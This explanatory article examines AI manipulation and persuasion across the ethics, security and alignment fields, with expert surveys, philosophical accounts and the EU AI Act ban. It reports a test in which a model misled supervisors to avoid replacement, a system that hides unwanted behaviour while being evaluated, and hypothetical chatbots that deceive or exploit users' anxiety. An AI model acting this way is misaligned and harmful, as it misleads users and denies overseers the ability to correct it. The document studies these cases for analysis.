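# AI manipulation and persuasion as a shared concern of ethicists, security specialists and alignment researchers

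## What manipulation means and which researchers worry about it

AI manipulation means influencing people's beliefs or actions through an artificial intelligence (AI) system by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their judgement. Ethicists, security specialists and researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend) all consider it a danger of AI. They came to the subject through different lines of work and do not always mean the same thing by "manipulation".

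Suppose a woman owes £3,000 on a credit card that charges 2% a month, and she asks a chatbot whether to pay it off with a bank loan at 1% a month. The chatbot can recommend the loan by argument, explaining that if she clears the debt over two years, she will pay about £390 in interest on the loan, against about £810 on the card. She can check the sum, ask about fees and say no. The chatbot can also recommend the loan by deception, telling her that early repayment is free when the contract sets a penalty. Or it can appeal to her anxiety, possibly without saying anything false. When she mentions that she is sleeping badly, it can reply that debt ruins families, that her children will feel it, and that she ought to sign tonight.

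In the wide sense, persuasion covers all of these answers, since each tries to change someone's beliefs or actions through communication, but in the narrow sense it covers only the argument. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the narrow sense, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation forgoes that process. Simon adds that people easily conflate the two. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, uses the wide sense and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. It defines an output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what a user believes, prefers or does, works by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely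 to degrade the autonomy or quality of the user's decision. The lie about early repayment and the appeal to the borrower's anxiety both qualify. The paper treats deception, which means instilling a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. If the chatbot had access to the borrower's email and threatened to tell her employer about her debts unless she signed, she might sign without believing anything false. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues define coercion in roughly this way in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length study also led from Google DeepMind. They considered the AI systems of the time incapable of physical coercion but thought blackmail and threats by text were increasingly possible, and they singled out finance as a domain where a system could make such threats credible. People generally know when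 they are being coerced, but often don't know when they are being manipulated.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise while shaming a client about their body. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that influence one another, divides influence differently, sorting it by process into persuasion (information, arguments or framings), deception (false premises) and coercion (threatened or imposed costs). The appeal to the borrower's anxiety doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. It would probably count as persuasion, under "framings", because it contains no false premise and the chatbot makes no threat.

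Intention is a harder problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a later Google DeepMind study, builds on the 2024 definition but describes manipulation as *deliberately* subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often produce plausible falsehoods with no apparent purpose. If the chatbot simply got the repayment terms wrong, the borrower holds the same false belief as she would after a lie. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that AI assistants can intend to deceive in the literal sense, though they note that researchers can define intention in ways that apply to such systems. (Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden from its target.)

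### Process harm and outcome harm

The lie and the appeal to anxiety are objectionable regardless of how the loan turns out. El-Sayed and colleagues call this a process harm, meaning that the method of influence itself injures a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. An outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action, such as lost money, illness or a vote cast against one's own values.

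Honest argument does no process harm on their account, but it can still end badly, because people with good reasons may lack relevant knowledge. Someone may follow good advice and cook a child a nutritious meal with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An AI system may argue soundly for a healthier diet and lead a user toward an eating disorder. The borrower may take the cheaper loan for excellent reasons and lose her job a month later.

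A lie can also fail. Suppose the borrower reads the contract, finds the penalty and closes the chat. She has lost nothing, but the chatbot still tried to steer her with a falsehood, which is what makes its conduct wrong. One can object that her judgement worked, so it was not harmed. El-Sayed and colleagues leave some room for this objection, since they describe process harm in terms of decision-making abilities that the influence has in fact bypassed or countered. However, they define a manipulative output by what it is *likely* to do, so the failed lie still counts. There is also a practical reason to count failed attempts. Gabriel and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to establish whether an attempt at influence succeeded, because a belief or an action seldom has a single cause. Requiring proof of success would therefore exclude many cases of manipulation.

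Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. A chatbot that frightened a heavy smoker into quitting would wrong him in one respect but might save his life.

El-Sayed and colleagues nonetheless want developers to look at process first, partly because outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user reach a healthy weight and injure another who is already underweight. An evaluator can often recognise a deceptive or fear-inducing tactic from the conversation alone, without tracking what happens to the user afterwards. The researchers also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because people whose judgement a system has bypassed are more likely to choose badly. They rank deception and tactics such as fearmongering as the riskiest methods and personalisation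 as the least risky, because they think fitting true reasons to a listener respects the listener. But personalisation would also allow a chatbot to notice which borrower is anxious, and they acknowledge that it can make the other methods more effective.

Advertisers and salespeople have long done all this. El-Sayed and colleagues think three things are new in combination: a system that adjusts its approach with each reply, conversations long enough to influence someone in steps too small to notice, and a large volume of exchanges that no human reviews.

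### The three research communities

AI ethics grew out of studies showing that systems already in use, in fields such as face analysis, health care and search, treated some groups of people worse than others. Its researchers ask who is harmed, whose interests a system serves and who is accountable for it. When they study manipulation, they ask whether people still make their own decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, many ethicists consider manipulative content intrinsically harmful because people being manipulated are not in control of their own behaviour. The field's main conferences are FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society).

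Alignment research has different origins. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival, and to a later technical agenda on problems such as how to supervise a system whose work is hard to check. Alignment researchers worry about manipulation mainly because it endangers oversight, the human checking, approval and correction of what AI systems do. Developers train many models on human ratings of their answers, so a poorly aligned system could gain by manipulating the rater, as Gabriel and colleagues explain, and this would weaken human control. Alignment researchers publish mostly at the large general conferences on machine learning and language processing, such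 as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL.

Security specialists treat manipulation as the work of an adversary. Some study fraud, in which criminals use AI-written messages to obtain money or passwords. Others study influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change the opinions or behaviour of a target population. They focus on the campaign, while ethicists more often focus on the person in the conversation. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, proposes that researchers look for persistence, coordination, adaptation and the division of tasks between people and machines. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, ask platforms to disclose accounts flagged for coordinated inauthentic activity and to give independent researchers access to data. This literature is scattered.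 For example, *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run influence campaigns, cites articles in *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a paper at the ACM Web Conference, and reports from Microsoft, the Carnegie Endowment and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Two studies show that the ethics and safety communities work largely apart from each other. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same community. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years. They found 97.1% of safety papers at the general machine-learning and language conferences and only 63 at the three ethics venues. Ethics papers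 appeared at all the venues, with about two thirds at the general conferences. Silva and Oduro are critics of the safety field, which they accuse of ignoring harm to Black communities, and they define safety narrowly, so they count fewer safety papers than a broader definition would. Neither study covers the journals and institute reports that publish much of the work on influence operations.

Silva and Oduro report that studies with human participants made up 1.1% of the safety papers and 10.5% of the ethics papers. Both shares are small, given that manipulation is a hazard because of its effects on people. Their list of ethics topics includes misinformation and public discourse (187 papers), and their list of safety topics includes scheming and deception (14 papers). Neither list has a heading for manipulation, so their classification splits the subject between the two fields.

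### Three situations under one name

"AI manipulation" covers cases that differ in who, if anyone, wants the influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions all of them within a few paragraphs.

In the most familiar case, a person intends to influence others and uses AI as a tool to do it. For example, a fraudster might have a model write a message that appears to come from a borrower's bank, or a political group might use a model to spread extremist views.

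In another case, a company tunes a product for engagement or sales. The lender's own chatbot, for example, might earn a commission on every signed contract. Gabriel and colleagues cite an online casino whose software learns to recognise gambling addicts and offers them free bets when they are about to leave. In such cases people set the target, such as time spent or loans sold, but the software may have arrived at the tactic without anyone choosing it. Gabriel and colleagues also imagine a fitness assistant, trained to maximise engagement, that doesn't mention the risks of excessive exercise because the omission keeps the user exercising.

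Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a deliberate version of this. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an electronic book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of participants picked one, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored titles first, the figure was 26.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%, and fewer than one in four of those participants reported noticing any bias. The stakes were lower than in choosing a loan, since the book was free, but the study still separates process from outcome. When offered a dollar in place of the book, participants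 who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their choice about as often as the rest. Someone looking only for harmful outcomes would find little to object to, partly because the random marking meant that sponsored books were no worse than the others, which may not be true of a real sponsor's products.

In the remaining case, a system influences people in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. Alignment researchers fear this case most, but it has the least evidence behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can hardly regain it, as a hypothesised scenario on which experts disagree sharply. Published in February 2026, it judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It describes a test in which researchers instructed a model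 to defend its goal at all costs and then let it learn that it faced replacement. The model gave its supposed managers misleading answers. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the result is evidence that a model can mislead its supervisors to pursue a goal, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would acquire such a goal unprompted.

Any of these situations could produce the same message urging the borrower to sign tonight, and a reader couldn't tell which from the text alone. An ethicist would object to the message even if the loan left her better off. A security analyst would want to know whether one operator had sent it to ten thousand other people. An alignment researcher would want to know whether the model had used the tactic without being told to, and whether it would use it on the people who supervise it. It is therefore unclear whether the three communities fear the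 same thing or only use the same word. It is also unclear whether one measurement could serve them all, since counting the manipulative tactics in a model's answers measures the process, while comparing people's beliefs with those of a control group measures the effect.

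## How expert surveys rank manipulation among AI risks

If ethicists, security specialists and alignment researchers all consider manipulation a serious danger, a survey of experts should show it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 specialists from 37 countries compared 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. They can then revise their answers, and anonymity lets them learn from each other's reasons without feeling pressure to agree with more senior colleagues.

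The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, it was lower but at least 5% for every risk.

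Experts estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The whole panel was also asked to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common answers were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

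### Where manipulation falls in the list

The list has no separate category for manipulation. It comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts most of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Forms of manipulation fall in or near at least seven of them. The word appears in one category title, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", but that category also includes plagiarism, blackmail and sexual imagery made to humiliate someone.

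| Category | Connection with manipulation | Panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and influence | People use AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship in order to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour | Top-three concern for 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised AI misinformation leaves people without shared facts | Top-three concern for 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Systems have abilities that could cause mass harm, including persuasion and manipulation | Top-three concern for 21.6%; 21.5% chance of catastrophe under business as usual |
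| False information | Systems mislead people inadvertently | Among the five most severe risks; 12.8% chance of catastrophe under business as usual |
| Fraud and scams | People use AI to cheat others, including by targeted manipulation | Outside the five leading concerns |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | People come to trust or depend on AI, and others can exploit that trust | Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity |
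| Misalignment | Systems act against human goals, possibly by manipulating or deceiving people | 9% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations |

Using AI to influence others falls under disinformation if the aim is political and fraud if it is personal. Manipulation by a system pursuing its own goal falls under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. The lender's chatbot that earns a commission on every signed loan is harder to place. It might count as fraud, which includes gaining an advantage through targeted manipulation, or as overreliance if the borrower has come to trust it. An expert who worried mainly about commercial manipulation would have had no obvious category to choose.

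The published figures also don't show how many experts put any form of manipulation among their main concerns. Three categories that cover forms of manipulation made the top five: disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). The share of experts who chose at least one of the three could be as low as 22.1%, if those who chose disinformation include everyone who chose the other two, or as high as 65.3%, if nobody chose more than one.

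If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. Experts chose each of the three categories clearly more often than that. But random picks would have included at least one of the three about 34% of the time, and the actual combined share is somewhere between 22.1% and 65.3%, so it could be lower or higher than chance would produce.

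Even the exact share would overstate the concern about manipulation, because these categories include many other risks. The definition of dangerous capabilities lists persuasion and manipulation alongside deception, weapons development, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness (roughly, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances) and self-proliferation. An expert who feared AI-designed pathogens and had never thought about persuasion could have chosen that category. The 21.5% chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), which fell to 12% with pragmatic mitigations, also covers the whole category. It is the highest figure among the study's five most severe risks, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from persuasion.

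False information poses the opposite problem. By definition it covers only systems that mislead people inadvertently, which includes the chatbot that gets the repayment terms wrong but not the one that lies about them. The experts didn't keep to this definition. Saeri and colleagues print five comments on the category, chosen partly because they reflect patterns across several experts, and four of them mention deliberate deception. One expert puts the cost of scams in Australia at around $10 billion a year, and another writes that false information keeps fascist governments in power. The panel's estimate of a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from inadvertent falsehood therefore probably reflects some fear of fraud and propaganda.

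Comments on other categories also describe risks that concern more than one field. An expert writing about disinformation describes people falling in love with chatbot companions run by companies or foreign states, which then extract secrets or gradually change their views. An ethicist might classify this as emotional dependence and a security analyst as espionage.

### How categories and scales affect the ranking

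When respondents can name only three concerns, the ranking depends partly on how the survey groups the risks. The top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, combines malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a single row. If the researchers had listed these separately, the votes might have been split and none of them might have ranked first. The forms of manipulation, which were listed separately, might have outranked weapons and cyberattacks if they had been combined, although the published shares aren't enough to confirm this.

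Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings may have masked important distinctions and that some separately labelled risks overlap. Finer categories would have lengthened an already long survey, since the experts also rated which industries and groups were most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

The severity scale also affects the results, because nearly all of the ten kinds of harm it describes are outcome harms, such as deaths, financial loss, discrimination and damage to democratic norms. Rights and privacy come closest to process harm, but no column covers a person's control over their own decisions. Someone who objected to the borrower's chatbot because it exploited her anxiety, whatever happened to her money, would have struggled to rate that harm on the scale.

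The scale is also inconsistent about political manipulation. In the column for democratic norms, "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" counts as minor harm, the second of the five levels. In the column for toxic or malicious content, nationwide disinformation with social unrest counts as severe, the fourth level, and a global breakdown of truth and trust counts as catastrophic. Two experts imagining the same campaign could rate it two levels apart if they consulted different columns. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

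This may help explain why the two rankings differ. Overreliance came eighth when the whole panel named its concerns but twentieth by severity. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality were among the five leading concerns but not the five most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem larger, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. If the second explanation is right, process harm could be one of those things, but the study didn't test for it.

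In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. More than half thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including the spread of false information and authoritarian control of populations. Respondents rated each scenario, so they could express strong concern about several, whereas the Delphi panel had to choose. The gap between "more than half" in this survey and 22.1% in the Delphi survey therefore doesn't mean that concern fell between 2023 and 2025.

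Grace and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect. Their respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of fully automating every *occupation* only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and the researchers could not explain the gap of about 70 years. With effects of this size, a difference of one or two percentage points between neighbouring risk categories means little. The answers also date from 2023, before the current generation of models, so they are better evidence of what researchers feared then than of what they fear now.

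### Whether each community ranks manipulation high

Neither survey shows that several communities share the concern. Saeri and colleagues report rankings for the whole panel, and none of the charts described on the project's results page, MIT's *Severity & Concern*, splits them by discipline. The 22.1% who chose disinformation could include equal numbers of ethicists, security specialists and alignment researchers, or come mostly from one group.

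The experts' declared areas of knowledge are a poor guide to their disciplines, because each person claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks on average. Misalignment was claimed by 125 people, discrimination by 100 and disinformation by 96. These figures total more than the size of the panel, so some experts claimed at least two of the three areas. A breakdown by employer would not help much either. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, where all three communities have members, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies.

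The panel may also be more worried than other specialists, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. Of the 826 invitees whose responses Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% took part, and other experts volunteered through a public form. The researchers add that experts in a subject often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. These problems cast more doubt on the 21.5% chance of catastrophe than on the order of the risks, but the order depends on how the risks are categorized.

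The 2023 survey covers a narrower population. Grace and colleagues recruited authors from general AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and from one journal. Many ethics and safety researchers publish in such venues, but the sample left out people who publish only at specialist ethics conferences or in security journals. The survey is evidence that AI researchers in general took false information seriously, but it doesn't show that the three specialist communities rank manipulation high.

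### Manipulation in the ethics and safety literatures

Publications offer another way to compare the communities, though researchers may not work on what they fear most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the AIES and FAccT conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

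To compare the risks, the researchers listed 60 categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. They took an ethics paper that fitted a safety category, or a safety paper that fitted an ethics category, as a sign of shared interest.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven risks that both fields address: systems that people cannot interpret, misspecified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque training data, differences between training data and real use, and malicious use. They do not name manipulation in any of the seven. Malicious use comes closest, but their examples are of people who get a model to ignore its safeguards, corrupt its training data or give it unethical commands. None of these has to involve changing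 anyone's mind.

The ethics list does include related risks, such as polarisation driven by AI and emotional over-reliance on it, and the safety list includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user until he depends on it would fit both lists under different names. Manipulation's absence from the seven highlighted risks is weak evidence that the fields don't share the concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the seven most frequent overlaps, so they would have left out a subject that both fields study less often.

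Their best-known figure is that 95.4% of the papers do not engage with the other field. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how substantively it discusses the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged. This is a demanding standard. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field at least once, but most do so only in passing.

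The scoring is less certain than the precise percentage suggests. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found them convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check. Still, the main finding would fail only if the rarer kinds of paper were many times more common than the model's scores indicate.

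Only 163 papers did more. In 59 of them, researchers combined the two fields' concerns and engaged seriously with both. In another 72 they set the concerns side by side with little discussion of how they relate, and in 32 they attacked the other field's framing of the problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model to sort the arguments in these papers into themes and proposed five opportunities for joint work. Manipulation is not one of the five, but the largest bears on it. Among the 163 papers, about three quarters from each field discuss what evaluations of AI systems can and cannot establish. What matters in persuasion is the effect on people, and one objection quoted from an ethics paper is that such evaluations can measure what a model does but not its effect on human perception and behaviour.

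Ethics researchers are more openly concerned with how interacting with AI agents affects people, whereas safety researchers tend to study agents that act on their own or deal with other agents. Both would be interested in an agent that manipulates a user to pursue its own goal, but ethics researchers would start with the user and safety researchers with the agent.

Co-authorship patterns suggest the same separation, though an incomplete one. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The difference is statistically significant but not large. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had papers that matched search terms from both fields.

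Roytburg and Miller first sorted papers with two lists of keywords. The safety list includes "AI deception" and "strategic manipulation", while the ethics list includes "disinformation", "deepfakes", "human autonomy" and "attention economy". A paper saying that a chatbot deceives its users would count towards safety, while one saying that it undermines their autonomy would count towards ethics, even if both reported the same experiment. Some of the apparent distance between the fields may therefore be a difference in wording, at least on manipulation.

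Security specialists are largely missing from both studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare only ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to filter their papers and told it to exclude work on traditional cybersecurity threats. Neither study can show how security researchers rank manipulation against, say, malware.

A survey could avoid much of the trouble by describing cases instead of naming categories. Respondents could rate a chatbot that frightens a borrower into signing, a shopping assistant that secretly favours sponsored products, a covert campaign run through thousands of accounts, and a model that misleads its supervisors. If the researchers recorded each respondent's field and published the answers by field, they could see whether the communities agree about the cases even where they use different words.

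## Manipulation as a threat to autonomy: the European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, partly to protect people's autonomy, which the Delphi survey's severity scale did not cover. However, the ban applies only where manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it leaves out much of what ethicists object to.

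### Why manipulation can wrong people without costing them anything

Many ethicists would object even if the chatbot frightened the borrower into the cheaper loan and saved her about £420, because the interest rate would have played no part in her decision. The saving would have been luck, since the same message might have worked just as well for a loan at 3% a month.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider the threat to autonomy a deeper and more insidious harm. They had argued earlier, in *Online Manipulation* (2018), that manipulation is also a political concern because liberal democracy rests on respect for people's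 autonomy.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a critical reply to the 2019 article, argues that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. For example, a woman who lets a chatbot frighten her into one loan may otherwise run her life by her own values. She could complain about how the chatbot treated her, but an evaluator could not conclude from the tactic alone that she had lost her autonomy.

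### Hidden influence, trickery and indifference

Susser and colleagues hold the hidden-influence view, that manipulation works because its target doesn't notice it. AI researchers still use this view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that warns users about manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that the system hides from them. The lender's chatbot fits this definition if the borrower doesn't know that it earns a commission.

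But plenty of manipulation happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways a man called Irving might get a woman called Tonya to do what he wants. He could nag her, make her feel bad about herself, dwell on something she fears, or make clear that he will sulk if she refuses. Tonya would notice the nagging. A defender of the hidden-influence view could answer that she notices the nagging but not how it affects her, but this would make almost any influence hidden, since people rarely know exactly why an argument or a plea persuaded them.

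The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which calls this the most influential account, describes such trickery as trying to make people violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. A liar tries to make someone believe what the evidence doesn't support. Someone who uses a guilt trip tries to make another person feel guilty despite thinking that person has done nothing wrong. The account therefore covers Irving's open tactics as long as he knows that Tonya has no good reason to feel as he wants her to. It doesn't cover sincere mistakes, so a friend who believes that debt ruins families, and says so to the borrower, is not tricking her, even if he frightens her as much as the chatbot does.

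Michael Klenk also thinks manipulation can be open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he argued that manipulation is careless influence. He later preferred "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators when many are cunning and plan thoroughly. In his view, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. His example is people who share fake news to show that they belong to a group. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they don't choose what to share in order to give others good reasons. Likewise, a salesman who says whatever gets the contract signed is manipulating the customer even when what he says happens to be true and relevant.

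### Systems without intentions

All three accounts first described manipulation by people, and the trickery account is the hardest to extend to machines. It requires a manipulator with a view about what the target ought to believe or feel, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has one. If a company chose the tactic, the company could be the manipulator. But if software arrived at the tactic by itself, as the online casino's may have done, there is no manipulator under this account.

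In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues examine this kind of case, in which a system manipulates people without its designers intending it. They break manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and ask how researchers could detect each in a machine.

A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world, and the quantity that training maximises. If a path from a decision to that quantity runs through a person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to influence that state of mind. For the lender's chatbot, the path would run from the message to the borrower's anxiety, then to her signature, and then to the reward. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because training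 may never lead the system to discover the tactic. Language models can also manipulate people without such an incentive, by copying manipulative dialogue from novels and other texts.

Carroll and colleagues judge intent by looking for signs that the system is reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. It leaves consciousness aside, and they insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. One possible test is to change the situation so that the behaviour no longer has its effect, and see whether the system adapts. For example, an evaluator could retrain the lender's chatbot in a setting where frightened borrowers are no more likely to sign. If the chatbot stopped appealing to anxiety, it had probably been doing so because it worked. If it continued, it may simply have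 learned to do so from its training data. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, or on how much of it should count.

Covertness is also hard to establish. People may misunderstand what a system is doing, and asking them whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. It is unclear what they would have to be unaware of, since they could know that a system is operating but not how it chooses its words or what its developer trained it to do. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who is aware of the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. By this reasoning Irving's nagging is coercion, which seems too strong, because Tonya can still refuse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more flexible, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that can backfire in some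 cases.

To judge harm, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the system. People's beliefs and preferences change anyway, often for the better, so a change alone doesn't show harm. Even with a good estimate of how users would have changed on their own, whether to use that as the standard is a political question. It isn't an obvious choice if, for example, they would have become more polarised without the system. Some researchers avoid this question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a program that chooses the order of maths exercises exists to influence what students believe, and that students can consent to this.

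Indifference is the easiest of the philosophical accounts to apply to machines, because it depends on what explains the influence, and analysing incentives can help to identify that explanation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* therefore focuses on non-accidental influence, a weaker condition than intentional influence. But the indifference account may cover too much. If a chatbot learned to say whatever earned high ratings, one could call even its sound arguments manipulative, unless the raters had rewarded it for giving good reasons.

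### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if further conditions hold. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

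Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly.

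The Act does not define the prohibited techniques, so the European Commission proposes definitions. Subliminal techniques act outside conscious awareness, like an image shown too briefly for viewers to register. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence behaviour in ways that undermine autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can qualify as purposefully manipulative even if people notice it but cannot resist it. If the lender offered its chatbot in the EU, the lie about early repayment would be a deceptive technique, and the appeal to the borrower's anxiety would be a purposefully manipulative one.

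The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It excludes incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm, and it treats a model's accidental falsehoods in much the same way. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed a similar reading, in which "purposefully" distinguishes systematic manipulation from chance. A chatbot that misstated the repayment terms once would probably fall outside the ban, but it might be covered if it regularly misstated them in the lender's favour.

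One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards. This example would interest alignment researchers more than consumer lawyers. The Commission considers such behaviour particularly dangerous because it undermines human oversight, and thinks the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely.

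The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the organisation using the system, or the system itself. The ban can also apply without that objective if the system has the effect of distorting behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people stay healthy, but which exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them into exercising without rest or water. The ban would apply if users could foreseeably suffer a heart attack or similar harm and the provider had taken no suitable precautions. Authorities can act before the effect occurs, but they need evidence that it is likely.

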